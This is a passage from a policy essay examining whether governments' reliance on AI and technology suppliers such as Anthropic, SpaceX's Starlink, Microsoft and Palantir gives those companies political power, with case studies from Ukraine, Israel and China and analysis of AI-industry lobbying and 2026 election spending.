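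This supports the view that the argument is wrong about where the danger lies. On that view, companies like Anthropic are a weak check on the executive, because a president who wants to use AI against citizens can buy it from another company. The Pentagon was able to get its way without nationalisation or a new law because several companies wanted the business.

But the state's victory was limited. Anthropic kept its restrictions and most of its customers, and the government soon wanted its help again. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. The National Security Agency was reportedly using the model, and news reports said NASA had begun to deploy it too. Even then, there is no public sign that the Pentagon dropped its demand to be allowed any lawful use of Anthropic's models.

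We can't tell from one dispute how a different company would have fared. Palantir, for example, would risk more by refusing the Pentagon, but would also be much harder to replace. Anthropic's demand was also unusual, because it wanted to restrict what the military did, which publicly challenged Hegseth's authority. A supplier that wanted a higher price or less auditing wouldn't challenge anyone's authority, and officials might give in without much thought. The argument's fourth step is about demands of that kind.

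Public disputes are also a biased sample, because they happen when bargaining fails. If a supplier hints at what it wants and officials quietly agree, there may be no ultimatum, lawsuit or court record. Anthropic's defeat is therefore good evidence that the American government can overpower an AI company when it chooses to fight, but poor evidence of how often it chooses not to. A government that buys its AI from abroad also has far less leverage over its supplier than Hegseth had over Anthropic. He could threaten the company with exclusion and compulsion because it is American and depends on American contractors.

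## Dependence on technology companies outside the United States

Most governments have to get frontier AI from abroad. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the 50 top-ranked models all come from those two countries. In the bargaining model, a small foreign customer has poor alternatives if there is no deal, while the supplier loses little. So if reliance on technology companies gives them power over governments, that power should be easiest to see outside the United States.

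The best-documented case of this dependence is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink is not an AI product, but it shows the risk to an army at war that has only one foreign supplier. Ukraine relies on it for command and for flying drones, and has no substitute.

### Starlink in Ukraine from 2022 to early 2026

The first Starlink terminals reached Ukraine two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when Russian attacks had crippled the country's communications. SpaceX paid for the service at first, and the Pentagon took over the cost in July 2023, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Musk factor* (2025). Poland had supplied 24,400 terminals by the end of 2024 and was paying $50 million a year. Ukraine therefore depended on a service that other governments largely paid for, so it had little leverage over SpaceX.

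The first dispute is over whether Musk turned off Starlink during a Ukrainian attack on Crimea or refused to turn it on. On the night of 16 September 2022, Ukraine sent naval drones towards Russian warships at Sevastopol, and the drones lost their connection about 70 kilometres from the target. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on, according to Snopes (2023). Isaacson accepted the correction. But Ukrainians who took part insist that the connection stopped abruptly during the attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *UP*. This does not settle the matter, because a boat sailing out of the covered area would also lose its signal suddenly. On both Isaacson's original account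 and Musk's, Musk decided that the attack would not have Starlink.

There is stronger evidence that Musk cut off a working service about two weeks later. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that on or about 30 September he told a senior engineer to cut coverage around Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), which carries the Reuters investigation, says staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. The shutdown delayed the counteroffensive, but Ukraine later took both Beryslav and Kherson.

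SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate without identifying an error. A few months earlier, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." The sources believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear that some senior American officials shared. Nobody has shown that the US government ordered the shutdown, and Pentagon officials could explain little when Ukrainians called them in a panic. If the report is right, a private citizen changed the course of a battle without asking any government.

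SpaceX has also used its control in Ukraine's favour. Russian troops had been using Starlink too, and in February 2026, at the request of Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, SpaceX disconnected every terminal in the country that was not on a list approved by his ministry. The Star (2026) quoted an assessment that there were now "fewer assaults, fewer enemy drones, fewer everything". The Polish research centre OSW (2026) described a shorter effect, finding that Russian units had to fall back on traditional communications for several days but that by 9 February Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own terminals to the front.

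### Who slowed the service in October 2026

On 14 October 2026 Ukraine's military-grade terminals began to lose their connection at high speed. The limit was about 160 kilometres per hour, but one Ukrainian corps reported interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120, according to Outlook India's *Elon Musk Says US Government Controls Limits Affecting Ukraine’s Drone Speeds*. The lost connections made some strike drones almost useless, along with the interceptors that shoot down incoming Russian drones. Two people told The Atlantic that Ukraine lost naval drones in the Black Sea, according to a summary in Головне в Україні's *Ілон Маск отримав надзвичайний вплив на війну в Україні через Starlink*.

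Nobody had warned Ukraine about the speed limit. Its forces learned of it by contacting SpaceX's customer support, a source told Fox News. The slowdown came days after Trump criticised Ukraine for attacking Russian oil refineries and called for President Volodymyr Zelensky's removal. Musk had written that "Zelensky has gone too far", The New Republic reported in *Ukraine Loses Starlink Access as Musk Says Zelenskiy Went “Too Far”*.

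Accounts of who gave the order conflict:

- Musk said within hours that the terminals belonged to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, and that "the US military and ultimately POTUS" decided any limits on it.
- Reuters reported on 16 October that the order came from inside the White House (Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*).
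- The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 October that Musk gave it. Some of its sources said he had acted alone, while another said he had first spoken to Trump and other senior officials. The report, carried as Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, adds that SpaceX afterwards asked the White House to agree on a message that the two had coordinated.
- Trump at first said "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon". On 22 October he told reporters, "I guess the bottom line, he put it back" (Arhirova (2026), in *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'*).
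- Hegseth denied that Washington had reduced Ukraine's access and hinted that Ukraine had to comply with the terms of service, according to The Straits Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military*.

On 24 October Musk changed part of his account, saying SpaceX had closed a "loophole" that let Ukraine use the civilian Starlink service for offensive drone strikes, but he still denied responsibility for Starshield (Gândul's *Elon Musk acuză Ucraina că a încălcat termenii și condițiile de utilizare*). Both claims could be true if SpaceX restricted Starlink while officials restricted Starshield. Musk may also have imposed the limit at the request of someone in the White House. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had no control over private companies' decisions, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement that the government controls Starshield.

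Ukraine's defence ministry reported the same day that connections were stable above the old limit. The restriction had lasted about ten days, and public protest may have helped end it. There is no sign that Musk obtained money or a favourable contract from Ukraine. He or the White House exercised a veto over how another country fought. This is closer to the complaint Hegseth made about Anthropic than to the profit-seeking Chen and colleagues describe.

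When a change to Starlink's settings stopped drones in flight, Ukraine could not lobby American politicians as it usually does, because it did not know who was responsible. Alpert (2026), in *Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country*, argues that military technology has become a subscription, whereas an aircraft once belonged to its buyer when it left the factory. This slightly overstates the difference, since an air force still needs spare parts from the maker. But a shortage of parts takes weeks or months to ground aircraft, while the Starlink change affected drones already in the air.

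Ukraine has not found a replacement for Starlink on the same scale. The co-founder of a group that supplies the Ukrainian army estimates that more than 250,000 Starlink terminals are in the war zone. Elon Musk wrote that the front line would collapse at once without Starlink, adding that this was not a threat.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon in Israel

Israel is richer than Ukraine and has several cloud suppliers, and it lost much less when one of them withdrew some services. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had "ceased and disabled" some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not supply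 technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The company's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

Microsoft enforced its rule but probably did not stop the surveillance. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first report, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft also acted only after journalists had told it what to look for. Smith said the company had examined its own business records and not the customer's content. A supplier that respects its customers' privacy may therefore be able to withdraw a service but not know when it should.

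Israel had tried to prevent this kind of withdrawal in a separate agreement, Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon won in 2021. Israeli officials said at the time that its terms prevented the companies from shutting off services under boycott pressure or refusing to serve particular government bodies. In October 2025 the Guardian reported, based on leaked documents, that the companies also could not suspend Israel's access for breaking their terms of service. Google has said that the contract does not cover highly sensitive or classified military work. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against Nimbus. Neither company is publicly known to have shut off any Nimbus services.

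Premium Times, a Nigerian newspaper, describes the argument over Nimbus as one about who controls a system once a government has embedded it. Israel seems to have dealt with that question early, by setting terms while Google and Amazon still wanted its business. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that dependence gives suppliers power, since a buyer that bargains before it becomes dependent can use the contract to restrict much of the supplier's freedom to leave. The terms that protect Israel from the two companies are less reassuring for individual freedom, because they would also stop the companies from doing what Microsoft did for the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 had recorded.

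### Whether the power belongs to the company or to Washington

A contract with an American company gives a foreign government little protection if the American government orders the company to stop supplying it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person, including foreigners working in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, officials reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards and exposed their hacking capabilities.

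Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, some in the middle of a task and usually with no right to compensation. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

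The department published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Anthropic had a commercial interest in continuing to serve foreign customers, so the power in this case lay with the US government.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same to happen to other companies. They cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the US government approve customers for their most advanced systems. The government can then restore access selectively and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

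American sanctions can have a similar effect. According to *Architectures of AI* (Hammond-Errey, 2026), Microsoft blocked the official email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in May 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft has said that it never suspended its services to the court as a whole. But the court investigates war crimes, including some allegedly committed by American allies, and its prosecutor's email depended on a company that must obey American law.

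SpaceX fits this pattern less well. It has about $22 billion in contracts with the American government, which gives Washington leverage over it. But when Musk and Trump quarrelled in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He soon retracted the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already considered whether it amounted to notice that SpaceX was ending a contract. Musk may have been able to make this threat because NASA had no comparable substitute for SpaceX, whereas the Pentagon had competitors ready to replace Anthropic.

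A foreign customer is therefore exposed to decisions by both the US government and the company. The government can override a company when it chooses to, and a company can act alone when the government has taken no position or is divided. Either may have caused the October slowdown, or they may have acted together. For a foreign government that loses its service, knowing who was responsible would matter mainly for deciding where to complain.

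Building data centres at home does not end a country's dependence on foreign companies. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that about 70 percent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Open-weight models offer more protection, because nobody can recall a copy that a government already has. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. This suggests a country cut off from American AI would still have a useful system but might be worse equipped for cyber conflict.

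### Palantir in Britain and NATO

Some allies are adopting the platform that is probably hardest for the Pentagon to replace. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational command, in a purchasing process that took only about six months. In September 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir to look for military work worth up to £750 million over five years. A few months later the ministry gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition. Palantir also runs a data platform for the National Health Service in England under a seven-year, £330 million contract.

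Premium Times argues that when such platforms become part of health services or defence institutions, "dependency becomes structural". Switching is hard for the same reasons as in the United States, chiefly the links to data and the habits of users. Allies also have a military reason to stay, because sharing a system makes it easier to fight alongside American forces. A British minister who wanted to leave Palantir would therefore have to consider Washington's plans as well as the cost of switching.

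Palantir is not publicly known to have withheld service from Britain or NATO, or to have threatened to. Doing so would be a large risk, because governments supply more than half of its revenue and other governments would notice. An interruption seems more likely to result from an order by the American government. Britain has less protection against such an interruption than the Pentagon does, because it has no authority over Palantir's headquarters and cannot compel the company's American engineers to keep working.

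### Australia and the decision to go to war

Hammond-Errey contends that reliance on American technology companies weakens a smaller state's ability to decide for itself whether to use force. Companies could coerce a government by withdrawing a service or threatening to, influence it through their role in policymaking, or offer it incentives. At least 18 American technology companies offered services to Ukraine after Russia's invasion, often for free. Such help makes it easier for a country to keep fighting, and the companies could choose which countries receive it.

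Her main example of dependence is her own country, Australia. In July 2024 it announced a A$2 billion partnership with Amazon to build a cloud for its classified military and intelligence information. The data centres will be in Australia, and a local Amazon subsidiary will run them. If Australia had to decide whether to join a war over Taiwan, its ministers would rely on intelligence held in that cloud. They might have to ask whether Amazon or the American government would keep supporting the system if they chose differently from Washington.

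The danger is plausible, but Hammond-Errey does not identify a government that went to war, or stayed out of one, because of a technology company. She acknowledges that little research exists on how governments make such decisions. Starlink affected how Ukraine fought, but it was Russia that forced Ukraine into the war. Smaller allies had also lost some of their independence long before cloud computing, because they relied on Washington for weapons and intelligence.

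Hammond-Errey also argues that companies can sway decisions about war by shaping what the public sees on social media, but some of her evidence concerns the power of governments instead. She cites a 2014 finding that 97 percent of Russians did not believe that Russian-backed separatists had shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine, and attributes this to Russian state control of information.

### China

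The Chinese state has far more control over its technology companies than the US government has over American ones. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. A Chinese AI developer that publicly refused the army's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, could expect a harsher penalty than losing a contract and could not appeal to an independent court.

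It is harder to say how closely Chinese companies and the Chinese army work together. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, write that there is already "a tight integration" between them. They work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and make the claim in one sentence, while arguing that the United States should build closer partnerships of its own. American officials and companies that want such partnerships have an incentive to describe China's integration as complete. The legal power to command a company also does not guarantee that its engineers will do the work well.

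Even so, China is a clear exception to the argument's third step, because dependence gives a supplier power only where the supplier can safely refuse. The Chinese army may need a particular developer's models as badly as the Pentagon needed Claude, but the party-state can punish the developer's owners or replace its managers, so the developer gains little bargaining power.

Chinese companies' weakness has not made Chinese citizens freer. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese AI and surveillance companies, including SenseTime and Hikvision, over their part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The authorities in Xinjiang did not have to overcome a supplier's usage policy. Foreign governments that turn to Chinese models to escape American control may become subject to the same party-state's control. Woodward and Rogoyski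 warn that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models as Washington restricted Anthropic's.

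## How AI companies influence lawmakers and elections

In Washington, AI companies often cite competition with China as a reason to regulate them lightly. The argument's fourth step holds that suppliers turn their military importance into favourable policy, and appealing to national security is the most direct way they could do so. AI companies also hire lobbyists, lend executives to the armed forces and pay for election campaigns. But rich companies with no military sales also lobby and fund campaigns, so evidence of influence supports the fourth step only if that influence comes from the companies' role in defence and not just from their money.

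### The national-security argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the belief that every month gained in AI development does more for national security than oversight could "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, a country should win the AI race first and write the rules afterwards.

Abiri finds this reasoning in the comments that companies sent the White House in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", said state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models, also citing national security. Anthropic endorsed the goal of American dominance and wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but also wanted federal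 agencies to be able to test any powerful model quickly. Abiri's category seems too broad here, because government testing is a form of oversight.

Officials who don't sell AI make the same case for light rules. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. If AI comes to determine who wins wars, falling a year behind could be disastrous. Companies would also find one national law easier to follow than 50 state laws.

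Abiri replies that the case rests on three assumptions. The first is that a short period of faster development produces a lasting lead. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular chatbot ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But a chatbot ranking is a poor guide to military skill, and in the simulated hacking test of July 2026 the leading American models still got much further than China's Kimi K3. A short lead also does not clearly favour regulation, since a country only a few months ahead could lose its lead if it were delayed by a few months.

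The second assumption is that regulation slows companies enough to matter. Whether it does depends on the rule. A duty to publish a safety plan would probably slow a frontier AI company very little, while a licence for every new model could delay it by months. As it stood in November 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have required safety plans and reports of major incidents, and banned the release of "high-risk models". *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, an election group funded by AI investors and executives, said the bill would "open the door for China to win". Of the bill's provisions, only the ban seems capable of slowing a company much.

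Abiri is most persuasive when he disputes the third assumption, that the security gained by being first outweighs the security lost by deploying AI in a hurry. He argues that models released without checks could help foreign hackers and people trying to make biological weapons. The Trump administration reportedly acted on a similar fear when it restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026. National security can therefore justify regulating AI companies as well as leaving them alone.

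A company can argue that restricting it would help China even if it has no defence contracts. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The armed forces hardly relied on Facebook at the time. Supplying the military probably makes the argument more convincing, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Lobbying

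Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million, compared with $5.79 million in the filings. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods.

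AI companies spend little on lobbying for their size. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Financial Times, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). That was more than it had spent in all of 2025, but only about 0.02 percent of its revenue for those six months. Older technology companies spend more. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million and Alphabet $4.1 million, while OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry.

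Most of the issues the companies lobby on have little to do with weapons. Anthropic's latest filing covers children's online safety, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity, while OpenAI's covers copyright, and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told the Financial Times that AI raises the issues of export-controlled chips, telecoms infrastructure, defence procurement and social media liability "all at the same time". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said in the same report that the companies were lobbying for government support as much as against regulation.

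Nvidia won one of the industry's clearest victories despite national-security objections. The administration let it sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the 2026 defence bill, Bloomberg Government reported. Nvidia had raised its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025. The lobbying may have helped, but the government also collects a share of the proceeds from some of the sales, so it had its own reason to approve them.

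The industry has also won milder oversight than many of its critics want. On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the promise morally binding, which is much weaker than a law. But the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has formally demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy.

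### Executives in uniform

Staff exchanges are more closely tied to military need, because the Pentagon recruits executives for knowledge it lacks. In June 2025 the Army made four of them lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former executive of both Palantir and OpenAI. Three more technology executives joined in June 2026, according to *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* (Sampson, 2026).

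The officers keep their civilian jobs and advise the Army for about 120 hours a year (Univision, *Trump integra a ejecutivos de Meta, OpenAI y Palantir al Ejército*). Many soldiers resented their rank, which normally takes 15 to 20 years to reach, but the conflict of interest is more serious. Palantir, OpenAI and Meta all have contracts with the Pentagon (El País, *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU dirigida por ejecutivos*, 2026). The Army says the first four officers advised it on munitions supply chains, investment in its own factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and defence against drones. An executive could steer such a strategy towards the kind of product their company sells without discussing a contract. There is no public evidence that any of them did, and they advise the Army for only about three working weeks a year.

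In the autumn of 2026 Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of autonomous and AI-powered weapons, with roles for Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reported that Musk's company SpaceX and Anduril, which Luckey founded, could profit from the study's recommendations. Both men know the technology well, but Musk was also the largest donor of the 2026 election campaign, so his expertise may not be the only reason for his role.

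People also move from companies into government. Semafor's *Palantir revenue tops $1 billion on back of AI, government contracts* (2025) reports that several former Palantir employees hold posts in the Trump administration, and that some federal employees told The Washington Post the company was getting preferential treatment. They may be right, but Palantir's work on Maven had already grown under Biden.

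Political connections can also hurt a company when power changes hands. Anthropic hired several officials from the Biden administration, along with some Republicans. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Trump's officials complained about the Biden hires at a White House meeting in spring 2025. The meeting took place months before the dispute over Claude's military use.

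### The 2026 midterm elections

The AI industry spent money on the midterms mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them. One of these, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and campaigns for a single, light national law in place of state AI rules. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

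Its rival, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a non-profit in the same network. Anthropic gave the money on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may have had a limited effect, because a gift that pays for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

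NDTV Profit reported these results shortly after election day:

| | Main aim | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | light national rules that override state laws | at least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won |
| Public First | stricter oversight of AI | more than $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
| Elon Musk | electing Republicans | more than $445 million | Republicans lost both houses of Congress |

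Leading the Future's 41 winners prove little about its power, because many of them were in safe seats. An invented example shows why. If 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 97 percent chance of winning without help, and the other eight had an even chance, the expected number of winners would be

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8.

A group whose money had no effect would then expect to do slightly better than Leading the Future did. Crypto companies had already used this method to build an impressive record. Their super PAC, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

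Leading the Future did badly in close general elections. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier. Republican House candidates in North Carolina and Montana also lost after the network spent more than $500,000 on each. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

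The money was more likely to matter in primaries, which often decide who holds a safe seat. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million helping Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary in Illinois. It also paid for an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but did not mention AI. Both candidates won, but the group also backed frontrunners, such as Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, who probably did not need its help.

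Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. Donalds then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

### The Bores primary

The networks spent the most on a June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores received 35 percent of the vote and lost to Micah Lasher, who received 39 percent.

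It is hard to tell how much the AI money affected the result. Lasher had endorsements from the district's retiring congressman and the state's governor, and at least $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. The AI network that spent more backed the losing side. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies. Even if Leading the Future's money decided the race, the winner also supports AI regulation.

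But one observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought the super PACs spent the money mainly to send a message to other candidates. Fairshake did something similar in 2024, when it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Such deterrence would be hard to detect, because a politician who decides not to sponsor a bill has no reason to announce it.

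The threat looks weaker now. Brown won a Senate seat in November 2026 even though crypto companies spent $64 million to stop him. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Musk spent far more than both AI networks together. His largest outlay, about $205 million, went to the Senate race in Texas, where his candidate, Ken Paxton, lost to the Democrat James Talarico (The Straits Times' *US midterms*). Musk can afford more defeats like this. The New York Times put his total donations at $474 million, about 0.05 percent of his estimated fortune, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Humiliated as $500M Midterm Gamble Backfires*.

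### Voters and the fight over state laws

Many voters had turned against AI by November. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, and voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would now fear these voters more than the industry's money, according to a syndicated report published by NDTV Profit. He may be right, but the backlash does not fully explain why the industry's candidates lost. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran.

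Election results are an indirect measure of influence. The industry's central demand was a federal law overriding state AI laws, which Congress has not passed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Anthropic, then a Pentagon supplier, had lobbied against the ban. House Republicans tried to revive the ban that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

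Trump then tried to do much the same by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He said the country needed a single national framework to keep pace with China. Governors and lawmakers from both parties objected, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By May 2026 several steps the order required had stalled, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

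Pressure from Washington may have helped persuade Colorado to replace the broad AI law it passed in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The replacement is probably the industry's most concrete success against the states. Although xAI supplies the Pentagon, there is no sign that Colorado acted because the military needed xAI's models.

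In January a Democratic Congress inherits the question of whether to override state AI laws. The sponsors of the leading House bill are rewriting it to let stronger state laws stand. The industry will find it easier to block laws than to get them passed. A bill needs both houses and the president's signature, and in practice 60 votes in the Senate, so even a weak lobby can often stop one. Congress's failure to regulate frontier AI or to override state laws is therefore poor evidence of how powerful the companies are.

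### Wealth or defence?

The crypto industry gives the best reason to doubt that AI companies owe their political influence to defence. The armed forces do not depend on crypto, yet Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, gets much of the credit for the unusually crypto-friendly Congress elected in 2024. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the AI industry, copied Fairshake's methods. Meta, which is mainly an advertising business, spends several times as much on lobbying as Anthropic or OpenAI. Money alone seems to be enough to influence both lawmakers and elections.

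Someone who wanted to isolate the effect of defence work could compare suppliers with equally rich companies that do not sell to the military:

effect of defence work ≈ suppliers' success rate − other companies' success rate

Success here means how often a company gets the policy it asked for, because spending shows only how hard it tried. The second group, rich technology companies without much defence work, would be hard to fill. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell to the Pentagon, and even Meta has a contract and an executive in Detachment 201. Apple may be the closest fit, but it lobbies on different issues, such as tariffs and age checks in app stores. The comparison could also mislead if companies that already have good political connections are more likely to win defence contracts.

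Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. If Anthropic's influence had come from its Pentagon work, that influence should have shrunk when it lost the work in 2026. But Anthropic had little success with the Trump administration even while it was a supplier, as the complaints of 2025 show, and White House officials still wanted to talk to it about its Mythos model afterwards. The government's interest in a particular model seems to have mattered more than whether Anthropic held a contract.

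Comparing issues might be an easier way to test whether dependence gives suppliers influence. If it does, they should do better on questions where officials fear harming the military, such as procurement rules, than on copyright or children's safety. The evidence so far doesn't fit this well. The industry pressed the China argument hardest in the fight over state laws and lost in the Senate by 98 votes, while Nvidia got the policy it wanted on chip exports, although critics in both parties wanted to restrict them.

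The military's dependence on its suppliers may matter more in decisions that get less public attention than an election or a Senate vote. Project Meridian could provide some evidence, since its members are advising on weapons that their own companies might build. If the Pentagon adopts recommendations that favour SpaceX or Anduril, it may be hard to tell why, because Musk is both a supplier the Pentagon would struggle to replace and the Republicans' largest donor.

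## Secret contracts, domestic surveillance and individual freedom

The last step of the argument is that democracy and individual freedom suffer. Some of the harm people fear doesn't require the companies to have power over the state, because a government that buys AI entirely on its own terms can still use it to watch its citizens and can keep the purchase secret. So it matters whether each kind of harm has happened or is only legally possible, and whether the companies' power contributed to it.

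### Rules written into contracts

Tillipman argues that the rules on military AI increasingly come from agreements between the Pentagon and individual suppliers rather than from statutes, which she calls "regulation by contract". Lawmakers have to debate a statute and vote on it in public, and it binds everyone it covers, whereas a contract binds only the parties that signed it. If OpenAI's agreement forbids some kind of surveillance, the Pentagon can still use xAI's model for it unless xAI's agreement forbids it too.

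A contract's safeguards depend on its type. An ordinary federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook that supplies standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. An *other transaction agreement* falls outside that rulebook, and its only safeguards are those the two sides negotiate. If they don't specify who settles a disagreement or when the supplier may withdraw, no standard clause applies instead.

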